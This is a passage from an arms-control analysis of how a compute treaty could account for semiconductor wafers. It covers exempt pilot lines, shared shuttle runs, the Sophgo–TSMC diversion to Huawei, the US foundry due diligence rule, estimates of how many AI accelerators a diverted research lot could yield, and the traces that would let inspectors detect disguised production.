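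The Bureau is concerned with where machines go, but the danger for a wafer account is that unfinished wafers move to an exempt line. Suppose a production fab keeps an account and the pilot line next door is exempt. The fab starts 500 wafers (an invented number), builds the transistors, and sends the wafers to the pilot line, recording them as transferred to research. The pilot line then adds the wiring. The fab's account balances because it records every wafer that left, but no account includes the 500 finished wafers.

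Sending wafers in the other direction would be riskier for a cheat, because the fab would have 500 finished wafers that it had never started. A treaty could prevent cheating in both directions by treating all buildings that exchange unfinished wafers as one facility, whoever owns them and whether or not a bridge connects them. Alternatively, it could require each building to keep its own account, and both the sending and receiving buildings to record every transfer.

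Research and production sometimes share a building, so a treaty can't draw a boundary between them. *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, a 2023 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, described SMIC's SN2 fab in Shanghai as the site of both the company's advanced research and its mass production of 7-nanometre chips. SMIC had been selling such chips, at first for cryptocurrency mining, since July 2022 at the latest and possibly since July 2021. By October 2024, according to Patel and colleagues, it had run tens of thousands of wafers for Huawei's AI chips on its 7-nanometre process and the one after it. A treaty that exempted SN2 as a research site would have left out one of the most important fabs.

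### Four possible tests

A treaty could ask owners what each line is for, but their answers may not be enough to classify it. Many would answer honestly, and Rapidus has never hidden its intention to manufacture. When a commenter asked the Bureau of Industry and Security whether a customer's signed statement about end use would be enough, the bureau replied that such a statement is good practice but "not by itself determinative". Exporters must also weigh everything else they learn in the normal course of business, and they break the rules if they deliberately avoid finding out.

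SMIC's purchases show how hard it can be for outsiders to check a stated purpose. CSIS quotes an allegation by SemiAnalysis that SMIC bought machines for 28-nanometre production and used them for 7-nanometre chips. One industry source told CSIS that illegal diversion of materials and spare parts was "rampant", while others said the rumours about complete machines were entirely false. CSIS found no proof either way. An owner can also declare a purpose truthfully and then change it within a year.

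A test based on installed capacity depends less on anyone's honesty. A treaty could exempt lines below a certain number of wafer starts, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention limits the size of reaction vessels at certain small facilities. Inspectors would need to measure capacity inside the plant, because outside estimates are poor. In *The chip landscape*, the OECD compares two commercial databases with the eleven logic chip processes that Samsung's contract chipmaking business says it offers. One database has five processes, two of which are not on Samsung's list, and the other has eight, four of which are not. The OECD also thinks that China's real capacity is probably higher than its own estimate, partly because Chinese companies have little reason to publish figures.

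Capacity also depends on how a line is run. The research fab that Ramamurthi and colleagues simulated worked one shift of eight to ten hours, five days a week. Running day and night, every day, would more than triple its hours without new machines. A growing fab can exceed its declared capacity even faster. CSIS reports that SN1, SMIC's other advanced fab in Shanghai, was making 3,000 wafers a month in late 2019, and that SMIC claimed a capacity of 15,000 by the end of 2020. Any threshold would also have to be very low, since even 100 wafers a month can hold about 6,000 full-size accelerator dies.

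A test that counts wafers shipped can miss a factory, because a company can store finished wafers for years or package the chips and use them in its own computers. Wafers moved to a connected building might not count as shipped either. The test does ignore experiments that never leave the building, but it can still catch harmless work, since a laboratory that works to order may send its partners test wafers that nobody could use in a computer. Inspectors would also learn that a line is a factory only after the chips had gone.

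The most useful test is whether a line can take a blank wafer through every step of an advanced process. This test does not depend on motives, sales or volume, and it would have covered SN2 from its first complete 7-nanometre wafer. But the capability is hard to prove. Ramamurthi and colleagues note that research and production fabs may have similar tools, and CSIS reports that nearly all the machines for chips of 10 nanometres and below can also make chips of 14 nanometres and above. Chipmakers sometimes reuse more than 90 percent of their equipment between these nodes, so a list of machines would make many older fabs look advanced.

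The absence of a particular machine is weak evidence too. SMIC could not buy extreme ultraviolet scanners, the most advanced lithography machines, but it made its 7-nanometre chips without them. Inspectors would learn more from the records of completed wafers, or from examining a completed wafer.

They would also need a definition of "advanced" that a manufacturer cannot change by renaming its process. American law has no single definition. CSIS describes the export rule as covering logic chips of 16 nanometres and below. For CHIPS Act purposes, the *Legacy semiconductor* section of the Code of Federal Regulations, still in force in June 2026, treats chips with conventional flat transistors as legacy technology if they are of the 28-nanometre generation or earlier. A 22-nanometre line making flat transistors could therefore fall outside the export rule without counting as legacy under the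 CHIPS Act definition.

Memory chips show how much a process's label can matter. The original export rule covered the type of memory used in high-bandwidth memory if it was made at 18 nanometres or less. According to Patel and colleagues, the 2023 rules changed how this figure is calculated, which put the Chinese manufacturer CXMT out of range without any change to its process. CXMT also relabelled its process from 17 or 18.5 nanometres to 19. In December 2024, the Bureau replaced the 18-nanometre criterion with two physical measures, covering chips with a memory cell smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres or a density above 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre. Inspectors can check both on the chip, whatever the manufacturer calls the process. A treaty could use a similar measure for accelerators, such as transistors per square millimetre.

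Even with a good definition, a company could leave its pilot line one step short of a full flow and finish the wafers in another building. The test therefore has to cover all buildings that exchange unfinished wafers, even if they have different owners. With that condition, full-flow capability is the best basis for requiring an account. Capacity is more useful for deciding how often inspectors should visit.

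Under this rule, imec and CEA-Leti would have to keep accounts for any line that can finish an advanced wafer, although neither sells chips in volume. This would be considerable work for a cleanroom with 2,500 lots and handwritten recipes. A laboratory that can run only short-loop wafers would not need an account, but it would have to notify inspectors before installing the machines it still needed for a full flow.

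## How do shared shuttle runs work, and could they supply AI chips in quantity?

Even an ordinary production fab runs some wafers that each carry designs from dozens of customers. Customers on these shuttle wafers share a mask set, which cuts the cost of a prototype by up to 90 percent, according to the *CyberShuttle* page of TSMC, a foundry that makes chips to other companies' designs. TSMC launches up to ten shuttles a month, on processes from 0.5 micrometres, which was advanced in the early 1990s, to 2 nanometres.

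### From booking to delivery

USJC, a Japanese foundry, offers shuttles on its 55- and 40-nanometre processes and publishes the procedure. A customer gets an estimate, signs a non-disclosure agreement and receives the design rules and component libraries for the process. The customer then books a place, designs the chip and sends in the layout file. USJC checks the file, makes the wafers and delivers the dies with electrical measurements. It sets deadlines in advance, and for one 55-nanometre shuttle in 2026, booking closed on 25 August and designs were due at the end of September. Under GlobalFoundries' *GlobalShuttle multi-project wafer program*, each shuttle has a planned month, but the run goes ahead only once enough customers have signed up.

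Before making the masks, the foundry arranges all the designs side by side in one exposure field. USJC gives each 55-nanometre customer a square 4.07 mm on each side, and a full-size field has room for at most 48 of these, in six columns and eight rows. The scanner then repeats the field across the wafer. A design that appears once in the field therefore appears about sixty times on a 300 mm wafer, and USJC's standard delivery is 60 dies per wafer.

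Cutting up a shuttle wafer can destroy some of the designs. Graening, Talukdar and colleagues (2025) explain in *CATCH* that a saw normally cuts straight across the whole wafer, so the dies have to sit on a grid. Equal squares fit a grid, but a shuttle may mix chips of different sizes. Suppose two dies, each 5 mm tall, sit one above the other, next to a die 10 mm tall. The cut that separates the two short dies goes through the middle of the tall one. The foundry may therefore need two wafers to supply all three customers, one sawn to save the short dies and the other to save the tall ones. Plasma dicing, which etches away the gaps between dies, allows more freedom and might save all three.

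Inspectors would therefore need each wafer's cutting plan as well as the arrangement of its designs. Otherwise, a foundry could keep good dies and record them as destroyed in cutting.

Multi-layer masks also reduce mask costs, but they serve only one customer. Each plate carries several layers of the same design. With four layers to a plate, the foundry needs a quarter as many plates, but each exposure prints only a quarter of the usual field. This limits the die to about 214 square millimetres, and the scanner needs about four times as many exposures. Because these wafers carry one design for one customer, a wafer account can treat them like any others.

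### How many dies a shuttle could supply

For a 300 mm wafer with full-size fields, the number of dies before any losses is roughly

*60 × copies in each field × wafers run*

The die sizes below are illustrative, apart from USJC's square.

| Design | Copies per field | Share of field | Dies per wafer | Dies per lot of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test chip, 2 mm² | 1 | 0.2% | 60 | 1,500 |
| USJC's 55 nm square, 16.6 mm² | 1 | 2% | 60 | 1,500 |
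| Small accelerator, 214 mm² | 1 | 25% | 60 | 1,500 |
| Small accelerator, 214 mm² | 4 | 100% | 240 | 6,000 |
| Largest accelerator, 858 mm² | 1 | 100% | 60 | 1,500 |

An accelerator that fills the exposure field leaves no room for anyone else's design, so its maker has to pay for the whole mask set. Shuttles are better suited to test chips, smaller accelerators and chiplets, dies that a packaging company joins into one processor.

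Prices also discourage large designs. Europractice, a European service that books shuttle space for universities, lists its prices for TSMC's 7-nanometre process in *TSMC University FinFET Program*. The minimum area of 2 square millimetres costs €49,050, and each extra 0.1 square millimetres costs €2,384. If the same rate applied to larger dies, a 214-square-millimetre accelerator would cost about €5 million and a full field about €20 million. Anyone who wanted thousands of large accelerators would do better to buy a mask set. Foundries encourage customers to do this once their designs work, and GlobalFoundries, for example, offers incentives for moving from a shuttle to production.

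A cheat would have other reasons to use a shuttle. Suppose an accelerator measures 26 by 23 mm, about 600 square millimetres. That leaves a 10 mm strip of the field, with room for twelve of USJC's small squares. The wafer then carries thirteen designs, perhaps from thirteen customers, and qualifies as a shuttle under any definition based only on the number of designs. A lot of 25 such wafers would still carry about 1,500 accelerators. A treaty's definition should therefore also depend on how much of the field the largest design takes up and how many wafers the foundry runs.

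Shuttles run for their stated purpose need few wafers. GlobalFoundries includes up to 100 dies in its basic fee, which two wafers could supply if the design appeared once in each full-size field and every copy survived. Even if TSMC ran a full lot of 25 wafers for each of its shuttles, which is an assumption, ten shuttles a month would use 3,000 wafers a year. Those wafers would be spread over many processes, many of them too old for modern accelerators. But once the masks exist, the foundry can make more chips by printing as many extra wafers as it likes.

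### A shared mask set used for real supply

Physicists have used a shared mask set to supply tens of thousands of chips. The chips were for the New Small Wheel, a section of the ATLAS particle detector at the CERN laboratory that detects particles called muons. *The New Small Wheel electronics* (Iakovidis, Levinson and colleagues, 2023) describes four types of custom chip that GlobalFoundries made on the same 8-inch wafer, using a 130-nanometre process.

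The exposure field was about 20.8 mm square. It held two copies of the VMM3a, which reads signals from the detector, and one copy each of two other chips. It also held some chips for another part of ATLAS and two versions of a fourth chip, in case the newer version had a fault. The wafer had 86 fields, but those around the edge were unusable. An 8-inch wafer has the area of only about 73 such fields, so many of the 86 must have been incomplete.

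Each wafer carried 113 copies of the VMM3a and 62 to 66 copies of each of the other New Small Wheel designs. Iakovidis and colleagues note that the number of chips that can be extracted depends on how the wafer is cut.

The detector has 40,192 VMM chips. Making them would take at least 356 wafers, or about fifteen lots of 25, even if every copy worked. Those wafers would also carry more than 23,000 copies of a chip called the TDS. The detector uses only 3,072 of these, so the physicists had to pay for about 20,000 surplus copies. The surplus doesn't matter for a particle detector, but if the extra chips were AI accelerators, an inspector would need to know where they went.

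ATLAS is a single scientific collaboration, so this was not a commercial shuttle shared by unrelated customers, and the manufacturing process it used is far too old for a competitive AI chip. Still, the example shows that a run can produce more than prototypes even when several designs share a mask set and a wafer.

### One wafer, many owners

A fab's records normally list one product and one customer for each lot. For a shuttle lot, they should list every product and every customer. If the fab instead enters "shuttle" as the product and itself as the customer, the wafer count can be right, but the account won't show which chips are on the wafers or whose they are.

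Shared wafers become harder to account for after they are cut. A wafer with 48 designs might become 2,880 dies that go to 48 addresses, so no single customer's delivery note covers the whole wafer.

The solution is to extend the account from wafers to dies. For each shuttle, the foundry would list every design, its owner, its size and the number of copies in the exposure field. It would then show that the copies it delivered, kept and destroyed add up to the number it made. The foundry already has most of the list, because it needs to know how the designs are arranged to make the masks. Counting dies is more work, especially if wafers in the same lot are cut differently.

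Even a single die can have many designers. Tiny Tapeout, a service for students and hobbyists, puts up to 512 small designs on one chip, with a switch that selects one at a time. Listing every design would add little to a treaty's account, which needs to show who ordered the whole die and whether it could serve as an accelerator.

### Brokers and university programmes

Many shuttle customers order through intermediaries instead of dealing with the foundry directly. In the United States, MOSIS has combined orders from universities, companies and government agencies since 1981. CMC Microsystems does similar work in Canada, and Muse Semiconductor, founded in 2018, mainly serves researchers. In Europe, Europractice (2026) supports more than 600 universities and research institutes. Its users submitted 753 designs to 14 foundries in 2025, and academic institutions anywhere in the world can use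 its shuttles.

Under these arrangements, a foundry's records could name only the broker, while a treaty inspector needs to know the designer. On advanced processes, however, TSMC also checks who is behind the order. TSMC (2023) announced a programme that gives university researchers access to its 16- and 7-nanometre processes through shuttles. Universities apply through imec, the Belgian institute that runs the NanoIC pilot line, but TSMC reviews and approves the applications. After approval, the university signs a non-disclosure agreement and gets the design data over imec's secure platform. Europractice's *Multi-Project-Wafer Prototyping* (2026), a leaflet for customers, lists AI and high-performance computing among the uses of the 7-nanometre process and also states that access needs TSMC's approval.

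A treaty could require the same information for every shuttle, with the broker and the designer listed separately. A university order for sixty dies of 2 square millimetres poses little risk. The customer's identity matters far more when an unfamiliar company orders a large processor, whether on a shuttle or in ordinary production.

### Sophgo's order and Huawei's processors

The best-known failure of this kind involved ordinary production. In 2023 and 2024, a Chinese chip designer called Sophgo ordered wafers from TSMC as if for its own products. The dies went to Huawei, which American export rules had barred from receiving such chips since 2020. In October 2024, the research firm TechInsights found that TSMC had made a key part of Huawei's Ascend AI processors. A letter from the House Select Committee on China (2026), citing SemiAnalysis, values the wafers at roughly $500 million.

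Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million of the dies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. In the South China Morning Post's *TSMC could face US$1 billion fine*, Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, put the number of chips matching Sophgo's design at nearly 3 million. At about sixty dies per wafer, these figures imply about 33,000 to 50,000 wafers, at $10,000 to $15,000 each. That price is believable for an advanced wafer, and the quantity is far more than any shuttle would need.

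A year later, TechInsights took apart several samples of Huawei's Ascend 910C and concluded that TSMC had made the dies inside, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025).

A wafer account at TSMC could have balanced throughout, because Sophgo placed a real order and the wafers it paid for left the fab. Comparing TSMC's records with Sophgo's would have found nothing wrong, since the false information was about the design and its final user. To find the deception, inspectors would have had to compare the dies on Sophgo's wafers with those in Huawei's processors, as TechInsights in effect did after the chips were on the market.

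### The foundry due diligence rule

The United States responded with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), usually called the foundry due diligence rule. Previously, foundries had to look for warning signs, such as an order for a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. The Bureau found that restricted AI chips could have fewer than 50 billion transistors. A customer could also order dies just below that number and have another company package them into a more powerful chip.

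The rule reverses the burden of proof. When a foundry or packaging company exports a logic chip made on a 16- or 14-nanometre process or anything more advanced, it has to presume that the chip is a restricted AI chip for data centres. There are three ways to overcome the presumption:

- The chip's designer is on a list that the US government has approved, or qualifies as an "authorized" designer.
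- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other listed places, and attests that the package is below a transistor limit.
- An approved packaging company does the packaging and makes the same attestation.

The limit is 30 billion transistors for the whole package. If the package has no high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The company estimates the count by multiplying the area of each die by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre, then adding up the dies in the package. At 100 million transistors per square millimetre, roughly the density of a 7-nanometre process, 30 billion transistors correspond to 300 square millimetres of silicon.

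This test is useful because foundries may not be able to judge a chip from its design file. The Bureau notes that contracts can forbid them from analysing the file, and that performance can be hard to work out from it. But a foundry does know the process and the die size, and treaty inspectors could use these to make the same estimate for every design on a shuttle without seeing any customer's layout. However, the limit applies to the finished package, so a small chiplet could pass at the fab and later become part of a large accelerator.

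The rule also requires foundries to report each authorized designer, the product names and the quantities sold every quarter, and to complete a questionnaire about each customer. Warning signs include a freight company listed as the final destination and a buyer who appears to be paying too much. According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, the rule makes foundries the main collectors of customer information and covers advanced logic chips whatever their function.

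The foundry rule's legal force became uncertain in May 2025, when the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a separate Biden administration measure. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, argued in a letter on the committee's website (Senate Banking Committee, 2026) that the foundry rule does not itself require licences and relied on the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement. On her reading, a foundry might now presume that a chip is restricted and still not need a licence to export it. She noted that the Bureau's guidance of 31 May and 17 June 2026 did not address this.

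In August 2026, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, asked the Bureau to confirm that the rule remains in effect. He also wrote that, to the committee's knowledge, foundries including TSMC had followed it from the start. The rule's questionnaire was still in the federal regulations on 6 August, according to CustomsMobile's *Authorized Integrated Circuit Designer Know Your Customer (KYC) Vetting Form*, a private copy of the text. As of that month, foundries appeared to be following the rule, but it was unclear whether the government could or would enforce the licence requirement.

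The Bureau names no exception for prototypes or shuttles in its explanation of the rule. A 2-square-millimetre test chip on a 7-nanometre process has about 200 million transistors by the rule's method, less than 1 percent of the limit, but the presumption still covers it. The low transistor count can overcome the presumption only if the foundry or an approved company packages the chip, and shuttle customers often take bare dies. A university that packages its own chips would presumably have to qualify as a designer.

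None of the 33 designers on the original approved list is a university or a shuttle broker. Until 13 April 2026, designers based in Taiwan or certain countries friendly to the United States could count as authorized if they supplied the required information and had no parent company in China or another listed country. Since then, they have also had to apply for approved status, and their authorization ends 180 days after they apply.

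A treaty that adopted the transistor test would need realistic density figures for each process. In the same notice, the Bureau corrected the memory-cell limit it had set six weeks earlier, raising it from 0.0019 to 0.0026 square micrometres. The first figure came from an industry roadmap, which real memory chips did not match.

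## How many AI accelerators could research wafers conceal?

A single engineering lot of 25 wafers could yield about 1,000 chips as powerful as an Nvidia H100. This estimate depends on how many dies fit on a wafer and how many of them work.

### From a wafer to working dies

A common approximation for the number of whole dies on a wafer is

*N = πd² / 4A − πd / √(2A)*

where *N* is the number of dies, *d* is the wafer's diameter and *A* is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area. The second subtracts the dies that the round edge cuts off, by dividing the wafer's circumference by the diagonal of a square die. Graening and colleagues count more exactly, with a program that tries different grids of dies, but the approximation is good enough here.

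Nvidia gives the area of the H100's die as 814 square millimetres, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA H100 Hopper GPU With 80GB HBM3 Gets Pictured*. Dividing the area of a 300 mm wafer by that figure gives 86.8, and subtracting 23.4 for partial dies at the edge leaves about 63. Nvidia's figure excludes the strips between dies where the saw cuts. An outside estimate of 823 square millimetres, which seems to include them, gives 62 dies. If the outermost 3 mm of the wafer is unusable, the number falls to about 60.

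Some of these dies will have defects. Roman-Vicharra, Sengupta and colleagues (2025), in *Simultaneous Multi-die Floorplanning and Technology Assignment*, use a standard formula for the share that have none:

*Y = 1 / (1 + DA/α)^α*

Here *Y* is the yield, *D* is the average number of defects per square centimetre, *A* is the die's area in square centimetres, and *α* is a clustering parameter. When *α* is low, defects cluster on a few dies and leave more of the others defect-free. When *α* is high, defects are spread almost at random.

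Roman-Vicharra and colleagues use 0.09 defects per square centimetre and an *α* of 10 as an example for a 7-nanometre process. The H100 comes from a newer process, so these values are only a stand-in. At these values, a die of 8.14 square centimetres has 0.73 defects on average, and the yield is 1 / 1.073¹⁰, or 49 percent. About 31 of the 63 dies would be free of defects.

A die with some defects can still be useful. The full H100 design has 144 processor blocks, but the main version uses only 132, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Launches Hopper H100, World's Largest AI And Compute Accelerator*. Nvidia can therefore sell a die with a few faulty blocks by switching them off.

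A reasonable working figure is 40 usable dies per wafer. The yield formula gives this number if defects are harmless in a little over a third of the die's area. To get 50, defects would have to be harmless in about two-thirds of the area. A figure of 30 is slightly below the number of defect-free dies.

### One lot against the draft agreement's limits

A lot of 25 wafers with 40 usable dies each supplies 1,000 H100-equivalents, about sixty times the draft agreement's limit of 16 for an unmonitored cluster. At 30 usable dies per wafer, the lot supplies 750. Scher and colleagues put the price of sixteen H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so 1,000 would have cost about $31 million.

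Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic at 50 percent utilisation (half of peak speed), settings they call "realistic but optimistic". At these settings, 1,000 H100s reach the draft's ceiling for a training run, 10²⁴ operations, in about twelve days. In 16-bit arithmetic, the chips would take twice as long. The 8-bit operations count in full because the draft uses the actual total or its 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

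A cheat might not need to train a model from scratch. The draft sets a lower ceiling of 10²³ operations on further training of models that existed when the agreement took effect. The accelerators from one lot could reach this in about 28 hours. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them.

Further training can make a large difference to a model's ability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) describes three Anthropic models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, that were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training. They scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of overall ability, and Anthropic attributes gains of this kind to the later stage, reinforcement learning.

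Inspectors might also struggle to find the chips after they left the fab. Scher and colleagues expect a data centre with 10,000 chips to be relatively easy to locate, but are unsure about one with 1,000. They think one with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. One lot therefore yields at most just enough chips for them to be confident that other methods would catch what the wafer account missed.

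### Twelve lots for a much larger run

A run of 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the draft's ceiling, requires 10²⁴ operations a day to finish in 100 days. The chips from one lot need about twelve days to perform 10²⁴ operations, so the run needs about twelve lots, or more exactly 11,700 chips from 293 wafers.

In a less favourable case, the chips use 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent utilisation. The run then needs about 29,000 chips, which would take 731 wafers, or about 29 lots.

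| Usable dies per wafer | H100s per lot | Days for one lot to reach 10²⁴ (8-bit, 50%) | Wafers for 10²⁶ in 100 days (8-bit, 50%) | Wafers for 10²⁶ in 100 days (16-bit, 40%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 750 | 15.6 | 390 | 975 |
| 40 | 1,000 | 11.7 | 293 | 731 |
| 50 | 1,250 | 9.4 | 234 | 585 |

The number of wafers needed here depends more on the arithmetic and utilisation settings than on the number of usable dies. Reducing usable dies per wafer from 50 to 30 raises the number of wafers by two-thirds, while switching from the favourable settings to the less favourable ones multiplies it by 2.5.

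In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic later clarified that this figure includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. On these numbers, about 300 diverted wafers could supply enough computing power to train a model near the 2026 frontier.

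backslashN called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov, replying to the post, pointed out that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more. He guessed that one of them, Claude Fable 5.0, might have needed 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40 percent utilisation, a run of that size in 100 days would take about 2,200 H100 wafers, or 88 lots.

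There are two other reasons why 300 wafers may be too few. First, Kaplan's figure is for training finished models, and a developer also needs computing power for the experiments that lead up to them. Second, a secret project might be less efficient than Anthropic. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report.

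McCandlish also said that Anthropic has recommended since June 2026 that regulation of large developers' models start at 10²⁵ operations. At the favourable settings, a 100-day run of that size would take only 29 wafers, slightly more than one lot.

### Three hundred wafers in a model fab

Suppose a fab starts 20,000 wafers a month and a tenth of them are experimental. That is 80 full lots of research wafers a month, or 24,000 wafers a year. A cheat could collect 300 wafers in a year by diverting one research lot in eighty, or 1.25 percent of the research wafers. In the 16-bit case, the share is about 3 percent.

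The size of this fab is realistic. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively forecast that SMIC would be able to process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below in 2026, three times as many as this fab. The experimental share of one-tenth is less certain, though it matches Rastogi's overall estimate for Intel's D2 fab.

Many of the 24,000 wafers would be short-loop wafers. In the simulation by Ziarnetzky and colleagues, only about a third of engineering wafers went through the whole process. If the same were true here, the fab would start about 8,000 full-flow research wafers a year. The 300 wafers would then be nearly 4 percent of that total, and the 731 in the 16-bit case about 9 percent. Inspectors who can tell full-flow wafers from the rest would therefore have far fewer wafers to search.

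Inspectors who look only at the fab's total have a harder task, because 300 wafers are 0.125 percent of the 240,000 it starts each year. Ordinary scrap could hide them. If the fab scraps 2 percent of its wafers, it loses 4,800 a year, sixteen times as many as the cheat needs. An account accurate to within 1 percent would be too imprecise to reveal the missing 300, which is another reason to track each wafer individually.

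### Huawei's Ascend 910C

A wafer lot yields far less computing power if the process is less mature and each chip needs two dies. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's most capable AI chip in 2025, has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. About 80 dies of that size fit on a wafer.

Published estimates of the chip's yield differ. The Financial Times put it at nearly 40 percent in February 2025, according to Tsai and Li's *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*. Three months later, TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) cited an estimate of about 30 percent from Mizuho, a financial firm. Both figures are more than a year and a half old, and Huawei was aiming for 60 percent.

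Industry sources told CSIS that about 75 percent of 910Cs survived packaging, according to Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*. If 40 percent of the 80 dies on a wafer are good, those 32 dies make 16 pairs, and 12 of the pairs survive packaging as working chips. At a 30 percent yield, the wafer provides nine working chips.

TechNode reports that the 910C performs up to 800 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which is 0.81 H100-equivalents. One lot of 910Cs would therefore supply 180 to 240 H100-equivalents, compared with 1,000 for a lot of H100s. The 910C lot would still supply eleven to fifteen times the draft's limit, and a third more than that if the published yields already include packaging losses.

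Training with 10²⁶ operations in 100 days would take about 36,000 of these chips running 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent utilisation. Making them would require 3,000 to 4,000 wafers, or 13 to 17 percent of the model fab's research wafers. If only a third of the research wafers are full-flow, a cheat would need 38 to 50 percent of the full-flow ones. Hiding that many in one fab in a year would be difficult. But training with 10²⁴ operations in the same time would require only 30 to 40 wafers, so a cheat could break the draft's ceiling with fewer than two lots, even using this chip.

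The result of this calculation depends on which die is counted. The main die of the original Ascend 910 measured 456 square millimetres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined*. Using this older die would give more than 120 dies per wafer instead of 80.

Huawei has since made its dies smaller again. Epoch AI describes the Ascend 950 as having two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, and thinks Huawei probably shrank them to improve yield because it expects to rely more on SMIC. A 40 percent yield for the 910C's larger dies implies about 0.14 defects per square centimetre. At that defect density, the yield formula gives 57 percent for the smaller dies, or about 82 good dies per wafer. These would make 41 chips before packaging losses, compared with 16 for the 910C. Each Ascend 950 has 40 percent less logic silicon than a 910C, but the usable silicon per wafer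 still rises by about half.

### Two-die chips from Nvidia

Nvidia's B200 also joins two large dies. It performs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 2.3 H100-equivalents. If its dies are about the same size as the H100's and yield equally well, the 40 usable dies on a wafer make 20 chips. A lot then makes 500 chips, equal to about 1,140 H100s before packaging losses. That is only 14 percent more than the 1,000 H100s the same lot could make, because each B200 uses twice as much silicon.

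Inspectors who count only chips can therefore misjudge how much computing power a lot contains. A B200 lot contains half as many chips as an H100 lot but slightly more computing power. Scher and colleagues list a single GB200 NVL72 server, which holds 72 of Nvidia's two-die chips, as an example of a cluster above the draft's limit. One B200 lot would fill almost seven such servers.

The unit of measurement, the H100-equivalent, may cause problems with later chips. The draft defines it as either 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second or a total processing performance of 15,824. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each input. An H100 has the same score for 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, because halving the bits doubles its speed.

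Nesov writes that Nvidia's newer Rubin chip is 4.4 times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so its score is 2.2 times as high in 8-bit. A single lot of Rubin chips could therefore count as more than twice as many H100-equivalents under one reading of the definition as under the other, and the annex would have to specify which reading applies.

### What would lower or raise the estimates

An immature process reduces the count most. With 0.18 defects per square centimetre, twice the figure in the example, a wafer of H100-sized dies has about 16 perfect ones instead of 31. With 0.5, it has about two, so a full lot has about 50, still three times the draft's limit. The expected number falls to about four perfect dies per lot only at around one defect per square centimetre. Some defective dies would also be usable with their faulty blocks switched off.

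In 2024, Patel and colleagues reported rumours that SMIC's yields on large AI dies were poor. The first wafers from a pilot line would probably have even lower yields, but the risk of concealed accelerators grows as the process improves, which often happens before anyone calls the line a factory.

A lot with fewer than 25 wafers also supplies fewer chips, and some chips are lost in packaging. If only 75 percent of H100s survived packaging, as with the 910C, the estimate would fall from 1,000 chips per lot to 750.

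Better algorithms, by contrast, reduce the number of wafers needed for a given result. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a result that takes 300 wafers today would take 100 in a year and about 33 in two years. The draft restricts research to try to stop this trend, but people could still use the improvements they already know.

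Davidson (2026) notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithmic improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. A threefold annual gain at the frontier might therefore be worth less to a cheat training on the few chips from a single lot.

A cheat could also take the lots over several years. One lot every three months would provide twelve in three years. In the model fab, that is one research lot in every 240, so an annual limit on missing wafers would have to be very low to catch it.

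## What would expose a production run disguised as research?

Wafers labelled as engineering lots still need the right masks, every process step, memory and packaging to become working accelerators. A cheat can enter a false purpose in the fab's software in a minute, but the wafers have to go through the same machines as product wafers. Fabs already keep much of the evidence this leaves, because their engineers need it to work out why wafers fail.

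### Routes out of the account

A cheat could misdescribe wafers in at least six ways.

| Route | Entry in the account | Likely trace |
|---|---|---|
| Product wafers with an engineering label | Engineering lot | Accelerator masks, a full route and no deliberate differences between wafers |
| Good wafers declared scrap | Scrapped | Passing test results, and no wafer at the place of destruction |
| Lots parked on hold | In process, on hold | A hold with no end date, or wafers missing from the pod |
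| Samples released for "evaluation" | Shipped as samples | More chips than the recipient could test, and none returned |
| Repeat orders from a shuttle mask set | Shuttle wafers | Mask use after every customer has received its chips |
| Pilot line run as a factory | Development work | The same lot many times over, then large packaging orders |

Inspectors have about three months to catch a wafer lot falsely labeled as engineering, because it spends that long in the fab before yielding any chips. They can have less time to catch a false scrap entry, which may be made on the last day, after the wafer has passed its tests.

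Lots parked on hold are the easiest to check. Engineers at Intel's D2 fab used holds to get round a limit on experiments, but the held wafers were still in the building. Each wafer has a serial number laser-marked near its edge. An inspector can pick a held lot, ask staff to open the pod, read the numbers and check whether the wafers have been processed further than the record shows. This takes a short visit and very little process data, and it works on a research line too.

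### What an experiment looks like

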